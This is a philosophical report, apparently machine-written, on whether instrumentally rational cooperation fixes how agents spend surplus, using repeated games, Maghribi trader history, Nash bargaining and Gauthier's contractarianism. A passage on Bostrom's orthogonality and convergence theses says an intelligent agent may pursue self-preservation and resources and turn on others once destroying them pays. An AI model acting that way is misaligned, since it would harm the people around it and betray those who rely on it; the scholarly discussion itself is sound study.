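# Does instrumentally rational cooperation determine how agents use surplus resources?

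## The question and the argument to be tested

Instrumentally rational cooperation is cooperation that an agent takes up because it serves the agent's own goals. Examples are a shopkeeper who weighs goods honestly so that her customers come back, and a state that keeps a treaty with a neighbour it dislikes. Game theorists study when such cooperation is stable, and moral philosophers argue over how much of morality it can explain. An agent that has done its share and satisfied its partners may still have money, time or power left over. This report asks whether the agent's reasons for cooperating also determine how it uses that surplus.

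Instrumental rationality means choosing the means that best serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on what artificial agents might want, describes it as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when it would promote one of the agent's goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, gives the example of an umbrella. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put it up, but they would have no such reason if the umbrella were full of holes or if they preferred to get wet.

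A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Final goals can be very strange without any failure of instrumental rationality. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still reason faultlessly about means, for example by scheduling his operations for Tuesdays. Some philosophers use "rational" in a stronger sense, in which a fully rational agent would also grasp whatever moral truths there are and act on them. Such an agent might well know what to do with its leftover money, but not because of its reasons to cooperate.

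Agents cooperate when they forgo an immediate advantage over a partner, or keep an agreement with one, so that both do better than they would alone. The partners need not like each other. Reputation, bargaining and credible commitment make cooperation attractive to agents with almost any final goal.

An agent's reputation is what others expect of it, based on what they have seen or heard of its past conduct. A good reputation brings opportunities, as when people lend to borrowers who repaid their last loan. The prospect of losing such opportunities can keep an agent honest even when cheating would bring in more at the time. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated dealings, gives conditions under which that prospect sustains cooperation in equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

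Partners bargain to settle who gets what. Two people who could produce something together may fail to do so if they cannot agree on the shares. Each compares an offer with the disagreement point, which is what each would get if bargaining failed, and a party that would do well without a deal can hold out for more. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive moral constraints from rational bargains. The starting point here is the simpler claim that agents who can strike bargains get things they could not get by themselves.

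A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because the agent has made backing out impossible or damaging to itself. For example, a builder who leaves a large deposit with the client would lose it by walking off the job, so the client can pay in advance with less worry. Like a good reputation, the ability to make such commitments is valuable because partners will enter deals that they would refuse to an agent free to change its mind.

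### What partners divide and what one of them keeps

Two traders, A and B, earn 100 together in a season. Neither could earn anything alone, so the whole 100 counts as gains from cooperation, meaning what partners produce together beyond what they would have apart. They split it evenly, 50 each. A needs 40 for upkeep and to keep B's business, which includes paying for food, carts, honest scales and the replacement of spoiled goods. With the remaining 10, A can fund a hospital, build a monument or burn the village of C. B's income is the same in all three cases.

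The last 10 are A's surplus, the resources an agent still controls after covering its own upkeep and securing its partners' continued cooperation. Surplus can change independently of the gains from cooperation, though the two are easily confused. If A had bargained badly and received only 40, the gains would still be 100, but A would have no surplus. If B became more demanding about quality and A had to spend 45 instead of 40, the pair would still earn 100, but A's surplus would shrink to 5. Theories of fair division are mostly about how to divide the 100. They can specify what A and B may claim from each other, but they leave open what A does with its share.

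C is an outsider, meaning a party that cannot reward or punish the cooperators and has no one among them to speak for it. C buys nothing from A or B, could not retaliate against them, and has no relatives in the market.

Researchers who study firms use the term "organizational slack" for resources beyond what it takes to keep partners cooperating. Richard Cyert and James March gave the idea its standard form in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a company as a coalition of managers, workers, stockholders, suppliers, customers and tax collectors, each of whom needs some payment to stay. They defined slack as the difference between the resources an organization has and "the payments required to maintain the coalition" (quoted in van de Baan, Hameleers and colleagues, 2026, *Cut them some slack*). *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* traces the idea from Chester Barnard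 in 1938 to March and Herbert Simon, who in 1958 considered organizations that pay an employee more than it would take to retain him.

Cyert and March's slack differs from A's surplus in who holds it. *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?* (Sigerstad, 2004) describes how they thought of slack as something the coalition's members receive, in the form of higher dividends, lower prices, wages above the necessary level, perquisites for executives, or public services beyond those required. A's surplus stays with A until A spends it. If A gives B a larger discount than B's loyalty requires, Cyert and March would call the excess slack, but for A it is another use of the surplus, like the hospital and the fire.

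Sigerstad also raises two difficulties that carry over to A. First, nobody knows the exact minimum payment, so A may believe that it needs 40 when 35 would do. Second, a reserve that looks idle may exist because some member of the coalition bargained for it. If B trades with A only on condition that A keeps 10 in a strongbox against bad harvests, then those 10 are part of what A needs to keep B, and A has no surplus.

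### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument that cooperation does not determine the use of surplus runs as follows.

1. Reputation, bargaining and commitment give an agent reasons that depend on what others can do for it or to it.
2. Those reasons cover only conduct that such others can observe and care about.
3. Agents have resources left once they have met those reasons.
4. Only final goals rank the uses of what is left, and cooperating does not itself supply those goals.

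So cooperation does not determine the use of surplus.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from how the three mechanisms work. A good reputation is valuable because other people act on it, a bargain because of what the other side contributes, and a commitment because somebody believes it. If nobody could help or hurt A, all three would be useless to A.

The argument depends much more on premise 2. Under this premise, partners have no control over a use of the surplus unless they both observe it and care about it. B may never learn about the fire, or may learn about it and not care. But even if B's income stays the same, B might be horrified and take its custom elsewhere at a loss. A would then have an instrumental reason to leave the village alone, but that reason would come from B's own final goals. If A's best customer loathed C, the same concern for custom would count in favour of the fire.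 Even if B doesn't care about C, it might treat the fire as evidence about A, since someone who burns a village when nobody can stop him may not be safe to deal with once he has the upper hand. How far that inference extends is one of the main cruxes, because the more conduct partners observe and interpret in this way, the fewer uses of the surplus premise 2 exempts from their control.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and economists have long disagreed about it. Van de Baan and colleagues sort the literature into a view of slack as a useful buffer, a neoclassical view of slack as waste that an efficient firm would eliminate, and an intermediate view that some slack is good but too much breeds complacency. If competition eliminated everything beyond necessary payments, A would have no last 10 to spend. The buffer view raises a different problem for the premise, because it treats apparent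 surplus as upkeep. Using the annual reports of Dutch hospitals from 2017 to 2021, van de Baan and colleagues found that COVID-19 raised staff absenteeism less in hospitals with larger financial reserves or more room to borrow, so money that seemed idle in 2019 was useful by 2020. But they also found a U-shaped relation between staffing levels and staff turnover, with additional staff associated with more departures past some point. This is a correlation in one sector of one country over five years, but it fits the idea that the cost of holding a coalition together has a ceiling and that an organization can have more than it needs.

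Premise 4 has the tightest logic. Let *u*(*x*, *r*) be the value to A of using its last 10 in way *x* when B responds with *r*. The example stipulates that *r* is the same for the hospital, the monument and the fire, so any difference between *u*(hospital, *r*) and *u*(fire, *r*) must come from how much A wants what each use would bring about. The three uses can be strictly ranked in six ways. Each ranking is that of some possible trader, and all six traders would have identical accounts with B.

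In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves a general result of this kind. Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function that gives every way the world might be a number, which is higher the better it satisfies the agent. Gallow calls one act more rational than another when its expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability, is greater. Then for any two acts whose expected consequences differ, each is more rational than the other under infinitely many desires. Intuitively, if two acts lead to different things, such as a hospital and a burnt village, an agent could want either one more, with any strength.

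The second half of premise 4, that cooperating does not supply final goals, is more open to objection. Bostrom, who otherwise supports the argument, observes that an agent may lose good deals because partners cannot trust it to do its part. It might therefore adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change. Here the wish to cooperate does produce a new final goal. But that goal is to keep its promises to those it made them to, and A made none to C. The example would come out differently only if partners demanded a wider goal, such as decency to everyone, or if the agent's goals changed more than the deal required.

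The argument is partly true by definition. Surplus is what remains after an agent has satisfied its partners, so satisfying them doesn't determine how the agent uses it. If partners observed everything and cared about everything, premise 4 would still hold, but it would apply to almost nothing, because every significant choice would already be part of what cooperation requires. The argument is interesting only if agents have sizeable resources that they can use in very different ways without their partners minding.

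### Three strengths of "determine"

"Determine" could mean that cooperation fixes one use of surplus, so that any competent cooperator in A's place would build the hospital. It could mean that cooperation rules out some uses, so that A could choose freely between the hospital and the monument but could not burn the village. Or it could mean only that cooperation makes some uses more likely, so that agents who trade would, on average, burn fewer villages than agents who work alone.

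The four premises are incompatible with both the claim that cooperation determines a single use of surplus resources and the claim that cooperation by itself rules out harming outsiders. Cooperation rules out whatever partners would notice and punish, which may be a lot, but if B is indifferent to C, the fire remains one of A's options. The premises imply nothing about how likely such harm is. A single well-documented case of people who dealt reliably with their partners and spent the proceeds on destroying outsiders would show that cooperation does not exclude such conduct, but not that the conduct is as common among cooperators as among anyone else.

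Gallow's result has the same limit. As Gallow notes, infinitely many desires can favour an act without making it probable. Gallow therefore supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether instrumental rationality would still bias its choices. Gallow finds that the agent would lean towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow it more choices later. The last tendency might lead A to put the 10 in the bank, but that gives C little comfort, since A could still spend the money on a fire next year.

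### Goals that vary, means that converge

The argument resembles two theses that Bostrom put forward together. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence, by which he means roughly instrumental rationality, can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples include self-preservation and acquiring resources. A good reputation and the ability to commit oneself seem to belong on the list too, at least for agents that need one another. On this view, convergence explains why traders with nothing else in common all give B honest weight, and orthogonality explains why they differ in what they do with the last 10.

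Both theses need qualification here. Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations are possible, and Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among the possible ones. He adds that members of an intelligent social species might well feel group loyalty, resent free-riders and care about how they look to others. If the agents in question are people, their final goals are not randomly selected, and the habits that make them good partners may come with some concern for strangers. On convergence, Gallow objects that a thing can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, but trying to become one is sensible for few of them, given what they would have to give up. Similarly, A's hospital might raise its standing with people it has yet to meet, but this gives A a reason to build only if the standing is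 worth more to A than whatever else it could get with the 10.

In a passage that Sharadin quotes at length, Bostrom warns on the basis of the two theses that instrumental values are a poor guarantee of safe conduct. An agent might promote the welfare of others because that is the best route to its own goal, but it will turn on them as soon as it expects to get further by destroying them. In the case of A, harm occurs without such a betrayal. Nothing changes between A and B, nobody breaks a promise, and cooperation is as beneficial as ever, but the harm falls on someone who was never a party to it.

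Other philosophers have drawn more hopeful conclusions from the reasons that agents share. Sharadin reports a common interpretation of Kant's argument for a duty to help others in need. Because agents have limited bodies and minds, they will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so each has an instrumental reason to want to live in a world where people are disposed, at least sometimes, to help one another. A certainly has that reason, since its carts break down and it may fall ill far from B. But wanting such a world is different from having an instrumental reason to do one's own share of the helping. A's 10 would barely change how helpful people are in general, and A could benefit from their helpfulness without contributing to it. The reason also depends on what others might do for A, so it falls under premise 1. It extends to C only to the extent that A cannot be sure who will be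 nearby when it needs help. A trader who thinks that it might be C has some reason to leave the village standing, and the strength of that reason depends on how likely this is. The probability is zero for an outsider in the strict sense, who can do nothing for A.

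## Reputation and what repeated dealings enforce

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to model why agents who would gain from cooperating may still fail to do so. Suppose that A and B each choose whether to deal honestly or cheat, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the honest trader gets 0. A does better by cheating whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B is honest and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B is in the same position, so two instrumentally rational traders who meet only once will both cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been honest.

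When trade is repeated, each trader can respond to the other's cheating. Suppose that A and B deal with each other every season, with no fixed last season, and that each values a payoff one season away at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. It is low for impatient traders, and also for traders who expect their dealings to end soon, because they may never collect next season's payoff. Suppose also that both adopt permanent retaliation, meaning that each deals honestly until either one cheats, and then cheats forever.

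If A stays honest, it gets 3 every season, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). If A cheats, it gets 5 at once and 1 in every later season, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Traders can therefore sustain honest trade if they value next season at least half as much as this one. The threat is credible because cheating is each trader's best response once it expects the other to cheat. For patient traders, the threat is also harsher than necessary. With δ = 0.9, A gains 2 now by cheating but loses 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42 if two seasons of retaliation follow before both return to honesty.

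### Reputation among many traders

In a large market A may never meet B again, so B's retaliation alone is a weak threat. Reputation makes up for this if A's other partners hear what it did to B and respond. The economic historian Avner Greif modelled such a system among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could embezzle the proceeds or misreport the price. Many of their letters survive in the Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo.

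In *Game Theory and the Institutions Around Us*, Greif (2002) assumes that there are more agents than merchants. Each season a merchant can hire one agent, who can either earn his wage honestly or run off with a larger sum. Some partnerships end by chance. Every merchant keeps an honest agent, fires a cheat, and never hires anyone who has cheated any merchant.

Greif argues that a merchant who lost nothing would still turn a cheat away, because a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest. An agent with a clean record who loses his post by accident can expect to find another, and he would forfeit that prospect by cheating. A known cheat has no such prospect to lose. Suppose that an agent can embezzle 10, that the discount factor δ is 0.9, that one post in ten ends by accident each season, that an unemployed agent with a clean record has an even chance of a new post each season, and that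 unemployed agents earn nothing. Greif's formula gives a minimum wage of about 1.1 for an agent with a clean record and 1.9 for a known cheat. Each merchant therefore shuns the cheat to save 0.8 a season, whether or not he sympathizes with the victim.

Greif cites a letter from a merchant in Palermo who sold his partner's pepper for 133 quarter-dinars. More buyers arrived the night before the ships sailed, and the merchant sold them his own pepper for 140 to 142. He put both sales into the partnership and shared the better price, although he did not intend to do business with this partner again. Greif concludes that he was protecting his reputation with other merchants. When a rumour spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money, merchants as far away as Sicily broke off their dealings with him, according to Greif.

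Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, shows that cooperation in Greif's model breaks down if finding a new agent costs anything and only the victim knows of the theft. The victim then does better to keep the thief, since a replacement would face the same incentives. Agents who foresee this will steal, and merchants who foresee the stealing will hire nobody. Harbord solves this by adding a custom that Greif reports but does not model. The Maghribis shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim. The prospect of compensation gives the victim a reason to fire the thief and denounce him, but it also gives merchants a reason to accuse honest agents. In Harbord's version, the community deters false accusations by calling witnesses and by letting agents cheat a merchant who has made one.

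Greif describes an example of that last penalty from the letters. A Tunisian merchant complained in 1041 or 1042 that, once people thought he had cheated, everyone who owed him money conspired to keep it. Traders could cheat someone accused of cheating without damaging their own reputations, so their concern for reputation protected a man's property only while he was in good standing.

Historians dispute how much of this system existed. In *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) argue that none of Greif's examples shows a closed coalition. In their view, the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents, much as European merchants did, and only some traders formed a looser network of trusted associates. They also hold that Abun's accusers had gone to a court of law, and that the traders who rebuked him were 315 miles away, not in Sicily.

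Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that the word translated as "court" in Abun's letter is *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered. He also counted the disputes over agents in the works his critics cite, and found four in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Greif accepts that the traders used courts for many purposes, but thinks reputation did more to keep distant agents honest. Edwards and Ogilvie think the surviving papers are too skewed a sample to show whether courts or reputation did more. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, accepts much of the criticism but argues that the business community, acting as a group, did help to enforce agreements, though in a different way from the one Greif proposed.

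All of them accept that a trader could lose business over a bad reputation, but they disagree about how many people would act on it. The number matters here because a dozen close associates will hear about less of a trader's conduct than a whole community will. But the letters Greif quotes concern prices, debts and accounts between merchants. They are evidence that reputation protected partners' money, and give little reason to think a trader would lose business over what he did to a stranger.

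### How much patient players can sustain

Permanent retaliation can support many arrangements besides equal honesty. Suppose A and B have an understanding that A may cheat every second season while B stays honest. A then averages 4 a season and B averages 1.5. B still prefers this to mutual cheating, which would give it 1 a season, and with δ = 0.9 neither can gain by breaking the arrangement alone. Even at the start of a season in which B expects to get nothing, keeping to the arrangement is worth about 14.2 to B, compared with 10 for cheating back and facing permanent retaliation.

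The folk theorem generalises this. It uses each player's minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this is 1, because A can always get at least 1 by cheating. An outcome is feasible if the players can reach it by some combination of actions, including taking turns. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that, if players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax value can be an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The players would also find it worthwhile to punish anyone who broke the agreement.

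With three or more players the theorem needs one more condition, and Fudenberg and Maskin assume "full dimensionality", which roughly means that the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another. Punishing someone may hurt the punishers too, so they need a reward that does not also benefit the culprit. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a three-player game in which everyone always receives the same payoff, so no such reward exists. No equilibrium of that game gives the players less than 1/4 on average, although two of them could hold the third to 0.

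Two self-interested players who know which round is the last will cheat in it, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can return in a long enough game if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is irrational in a particular way. Depending on the kind of irrationality that players suspect, the game can produce any outcome that is possible without a last round.

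This abundance is a problem for philosophers who hope to derive morality from self-interest. Michael Moehler argues that rational people who disagree deeply about morality would settle their conflicts by one principle, which first secures everyone's basic needs, as far as the disputed goods permit, and then divides the rest by bargaining power. In *Morals From Rationality Alone*, Messina and Wiens (2020) rebuilt his argument as a repeated game and found that the argument singles out his principle only with assumptions that go beyond instrumental rationality.

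The folk theorem's minimum payoff gives C almost no protection. Even if C counts as a player, it has no move that affects A or B, so its minimum is the worst they can do to it, and they can burn its village. An equilibrium need only leave C slightly better off than that.

### A rule to persecute C

People can use punishment to uphold rules that benefit none of them, as Boyd and Richerson (1992) note in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. "Anything else" could include cruelty to an outsider. One could add a rule to the repeated prisoner's dilemma that A and B must each spend *h* every season on persecuting C, for example by sending men to trample C's crops. If either refuses, the refusal counts as cheating in trade, and both then cheat each other forever and leave C alone. Neither trader wants C to suffer, and each would prefer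 to keep the *h*.

A trader who obeys gets 3 − *h* every season. A trader who is going to break the rule might as well cheat his partner at the same time, which brings 5 at once and 1 in every later season. So the rule holds if

(3 − *h*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to *h* ≤ 4δ − 2. With δ = 0.9 the rule holds for any cost up to 1.6 a season. At that limit each trader spends more than half of his 3 on persecuting someone he has nothing against, and ends up only 0.4 better off than if he and his partner simply cheated each other.

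Now suppose that each trader must instead spend *h* on helping C, for example by digging wells, and that anyone who refuses counts as a defector. A and B each spend the same amount as before, so the inequality is unchanged and this rule is also stable up to 1.6. C's welfare doesn't enter the calculation. The traders could also be just as honest with each other without any rule about C.

The example exposes a mistake in premise 2, which limited an agent's reasons for cooperating to conduct that others can observe and care about. B does not care what happens to C, yet A has a strong reason to join in the persecution because B would respond to a refusal. The premise should therefore refer to conduct that others can observe and *respond to*, which may include a good deal more of A's spending. Whatever A must spend on C to keep B's cooperation is part of the cost of that cooperation, and no longer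 surplus. However, this correction does not support the hope that cooperation will steer resources towards decent uses. Someone who knew only that A and B were excellent cooperators could not tell whether they harmed C, for example by trampling its crops, or helped it by digging wells.

Observation still matters as much as premise 2 implied. Suppose others always discover cheating in trade, but discover a refusal to persecute only with probability *q*. A trader can then deal honestly and quietly skip the persecution. With δ = 0.9, this is unprofitable only if *h* ≤ 18*q*/(1 + 9*q*), and the earlier limit of 1.6 also applies. If others discover one refusal in ten, the highest cost the rule can impose falls to about 0.95. If they discover none, it falls to zero.

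The traders may also need to know who refused. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extended the theorem to players who see only a public result of one another's actions. Its central condition is, roughly, that one player's departure must affect the result differently from another's. If A and B are supposed to trample C's crops together and the crops survive, each may be unable to prove that the other held back.

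Two traders who both dislike the persecution might agree to stop if they can talk. Each would save *h* if they dropped the rule together, and an equilibrium only guarantees that neither can gain by dropping it alone. Agreement is harder in a large group, because the first person to suggest repeal may look like someone who intends to refuse. But traders indifferent to C would also agree to stop digging wells. If talking removes every rule the traders dislike, then what they go on doing for C or to C depends on what they want for its own sake, as premise 4 claims.

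Large groups may also run short of punishers. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who make sacrifices to punish others provide a public good, so the rest of the group can enjoy the benefits and leave the punishing to them. Greif's merchants avoid this problem because shunning a cheat saves them money. Other groups might have to punish members who fail to punish, and Harbord cites researchers who doubt that real groups do so. However, *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field data suggesting that people punish non-cooperators even in one-off encounters, where they can expect no later return. The more punishers a group has, the stronger its rules are, whether they are rules to persecute C or to help C.

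### What a wide audience values and can see

So far B has had no opinion about C. But a real trader deals with many people, and some of them may care a great deal about a burnt village. People often judge someone's character by how he treats those who cannot hit back. When they do, A's reputation depends partly on how A uses the surplus, which gives A a reason to spend it on the hospital rather than on burning the village.

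Work on human evolution offers some support for this. In *The moral consequences of social selection*, Boehm describes Richard Alexander's proposal that people prefer altruists as marriage and foraging partners, so altruists often pair up with each other and leave more offspring than less generous pairs. Boehm adds that groups act against bullies, thieves and cheats. Where people choose partners for their generosity, being generous to an outsider can leave the giver better off.

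The effect could be large. Suppose A trades with ten people like B, and δ is again 0.9. If one of them left, A would lose 2 a season from next season on, which is worth 18 today. If one of the ten would leave on learning that A had burned the village, and there is an even chance that he would find out, A's expected loss from burning it is 9. A will then spare the village if the satisfaction of burning it is worth only 5. But suppose instead that one of the ten hates C and would leave if he learned that A had spared the village. With the same chance of his finding out, A's expected loss from sparing it is 9, which gives A a reason to burn it.

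Thus, when many partners are watching, A's use of its surplus depends on what they value, which the theory of repeated games takes as given. They may care about little beyond prompt payment, as in the credit networks of slave traders. Adding partners makes it more likely that someone will object to how A uses its surplus, but also that someone would be offended by restraint. A will weigh each reaction by how much business is at stake.

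Partners who care only about themselves should take the fire more seriously as a warning about A if traders who are safe to deal with rarely start such fires. Suppose that one trader in ten is a predator who will rob his partners, and that half of all predators would burn a village like C's. If only one in a hundred of the other traders would do so, the probability that someone who has burnt such a village is a predator is about 85 per cent, and B should keep away. If half of the other traders would do it too, the probability is still 10 per cent, and B has learned nothing. In a society where respectable people routinely persecute C, doing so is no sign that a trader will rob his partners, and a trader who refuses may even look unreliable.

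People can also punish without drawing any conclusion about character. Greif left such inferences out of his model partly because of a letter in which a merchant called Maymun discussed a quarrel between a correspondent and an agent. Maymun thought the agent was honest, but he worried that an open accusation would damage his own dealings with him, presumably because the other merchants would shun the agent and Maymun would have to join them.

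Reputation also depends on someone telling the audience what happened. Harbord argues that Maghribi merchants could watch their own agents fairly closely but had to rely on others for news of everyone else's. One trader in a lawsuit wrote that he would have preferred not to make his opponent's doings known to Jewish communities "in east and west". He had correspondents in those places and a motive to write to them. C has a motive too, but nobody to write to, so news of the fire depends on travellers, A's rivals or A's own men talking. If A can be confident that nobody will talk, reputation gives it no reason to spare C. Experiments on anonymous giving examine what people do in that position.

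Reputation still rules out many uses of resources. A patient trader will not cheat partners who would find out and retaliate, even if it could spend the proceeds on something it badly wants. It will not spend so much on a monument that it fails to deliver the goods it owes B. Reputation also cannot sustain a rule about outsiders, whether kind or cruel, if members would lose more by following it than they gain from cooperating. In the example, *h* must stay below 2 however patient the traders are, because A can always get 1 by giving up on cooperation.

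## Bargaining and those who have nothing to offer

Threats of retaliation can sustain many ways of dividing what A and B earn together, including some that leave B barely better off than it would be alone. Bargaining theorists try to work out which division rational partners would agree on. Some philosophers have hoped to derive moral rules from the same reasoning, and such rules might limit what A can do with its last 10.

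The mathematician John Nash published the best-known solution in 1950. Let *a* and *b* be what A and B would get if they failed to agree, and let *x* and *y* be what each would get from a deal. Rational partners, in Nash's theory, choose the deal that maximizes

(*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*),

which is the product of their gains from agreeing. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The partners waste nothing, and partners in identical positions get the same. The scale used to measure each partner's utility makes no difference, and neither does the removal of options that they would not have chosen anyway.

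Suppose that A and B can earn 100 together and nothing apart, and that each values money in proportion to the amount. If A takes *x*, the product of their gains is *x*(100 − *x*), which is greatest at *x* = 50, so they get 50 each. Now suppose that A could earn 40 alone, while B could still earn nothing alone. The product becomes (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), which is greatest at *x* = 70, so A gets 70 and B gets 30. They still split the gains from cooperation equally, but those gains are now only 60, so A gets 30 on top of the 40 it could have earned alone.

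Shares therefore depend on power, meaning how well each side would do without a deal. The cognitive scientists Levine, Chater and colleagues give the example of a labour dispute in *Resource-rational contractualism*. Managers get better terms if they can easily hire other workers, and workers get better terms if they can easily find other jobs. The partners also do not maximize their total benefit. In another of the paper's examples, two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person would produce the largest total, $20, but the first would have no reason to agree. Nash's solution gives them five each, for a total of $15.

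The calculation doesn't depend on what A will do with its money. If A's costs stay the same and its share rises from 50 to 70, its surplus triples from 10 to 30. Bargaining power gives A more to spend on the hospital, the monument or the fire, but no new reason to prefer one of them.

However, A's goals can affect its share, even though the bargain leaves those goals unchanged. Suppose that neither trader can earn anything alone, and that A wants money mainly for a small monument and cares less about each further coin, so an amount *x* is worth √*x* to it. The product √*x*(100 − *x*) is greatest when *x* is about 33, so A gets a third of the money, whereas a trader who valued every coin equally would get half.

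### Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from bargaining

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that agents who maximize their own utility would accept moral constraints, whatever their goals. He began with the one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which a straightforward maximizer cheats. Gauthier argued that a rational agent would instead choose to be a constrained maximizer, which deals honestly with anyone it expects to do the same and cheats everyone else. If others can recognize its disposition, they will cooperate with it but not with a straightforward maximizer.

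Gauthier accepted that people cannot read each other perfectly. He thought they are "translucent", meaning that others can guess their dispositions better than chance. Suppose that the payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma and half of all traders are constrained maximizers. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other 80 per cent of the time and otherwise cheat, and a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 20 per cent of the time. Constrained maximizers then average 1.7 per meeting and straightforward maximizers 1.4. But if straightforward maximizers can fool constrained ones half the time, constrained maximizers average 1.55 and straightforward maximizers 2, so a trader does better by looking honest and cheating.

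Constrained maximizers also need to know which terms to keep. Under Gauthier's rule, each party first claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. Each then gives up part of its possible gain, and they settle where the larger of the two proportions given up is as small as possible. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and A could earn 40 alone and B nothing. A claims 100 and B claims 60. They settle at 70 and 30, where each gives up half of a possible gain of 60, which is also Nash's result. The two rules can give different results, though. The trader who wanted a small monument would get about 38 under Gauthier's rule and 33 under Nash's.

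Gauthier also restricted what people may do to improve their position before they bargain. Under his "Lockean proviso", an agent must not make others worse off than they would have been if the agent had been absent, except to avoid becoming worse off itself. Pushing someone into a pond violates the proviso, but failing to rescue someone who fell in does not, because that person would have drowned if nobody else had been there. Two castaways may each grab as much wild fruit as they can, but neither may take vegetables that the other has grown. Similarly, A may not burn B's warehouse the night before their negotiations in order to make B more desperate for a deal.

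Gauthier holds that morality roughly consists of the terms rational agents would agree to from such a starting point, and that they would be disposed to keep those terms even when they would gain by breaking them. If he were right, many moral rules would follow from the same reasons that A has to deal honestly with B.

### Objections to deriving morality this way

One of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's four objections to Gauthier's theory is that it requires agents to keep agreements they never made but would have made in an imaginary negotiation. Carlsmith imagines an eccentric who pays people ten million dollars to press a button that makes them tear out a handful of hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!". Pressing the button may be rational, but someone who never pressed it has no reason to tear out his hair. Gauthier therefore has to explain why a self-interested agent should keep this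 imaginary bargain and not countless others. In 2013, Gauthier answered that keeping to its terms makes society as much like a voluntary association as possible. Carlsmith points out that an agent may have no interest in living in such a society.

Carlsmith also thinks the theory gives the wrong kind of reason for behaving well. Suppose a bored egoist beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's account, the egoist has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, a bit like saving too little for retirement, and the man's suffering matters only because he would have bargained to avoid it. Carlsmith once found this objection decisive but now finds it less convincing, since anyone who thinks reasons depend on what an agent cares about will struggle to give the egoist a better reason not to do it. The objection also matters less for the use of surplus than for moral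 theory, because the wrong kind of reason can still lead an agent to spare someone.

Another objection concerns Gauthier's ban on threats in the negotiations. He argued that rational agents would not carry out a threat if doing so harmed them, so nobody would believe their threats. But he also holds that rational agents can bind themselves to act against their immediate interests, and Carlsmith asks why they could not bind themselves to carry out threats. Carlsmith prefers Gauthier's other argument, that both sides would do better if neither could make threats and would therefore agree in advance not to make any. However, this requires another imaginary agreement before the main one, and it is unclear who takes part in it or what they know. Without the proviso, strong agents have an incentive to rob weaker ones before the bargaining starts.

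Carlsmith's remaining objection is that the theory permits any treatment of people who are too weak to matter to the strong and whom nobody strong loves. He describes two men, Big and Little, who can each either create one happy day for themselves or give the other two happy days. Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he will burn Little, because three days are better than the two that Little could give him. Little has something to offer, but it protects him only if it is worth more to Big than burning him. Big would burn him for 1.2 days if Little could give only 1.1, and for any benefit at all if Little could give nothing.

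The proviso does not help Little, because it applies only between agents who intend to cooperate, and Big would rather have the fire. Gauthier also cannot reply that Big would have agreed to spare Little if he had not known which of them he would be. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, unlike those in John Rawls's theory of justice. T. M. Scanlon, another contract theorist, can say that his contract covers only part of morality and that there are other reasons not to torture a deer. Gauthier has no such reasons to appeal to, because he wants to derive morality from the pursuit of whatever agents happen to want.

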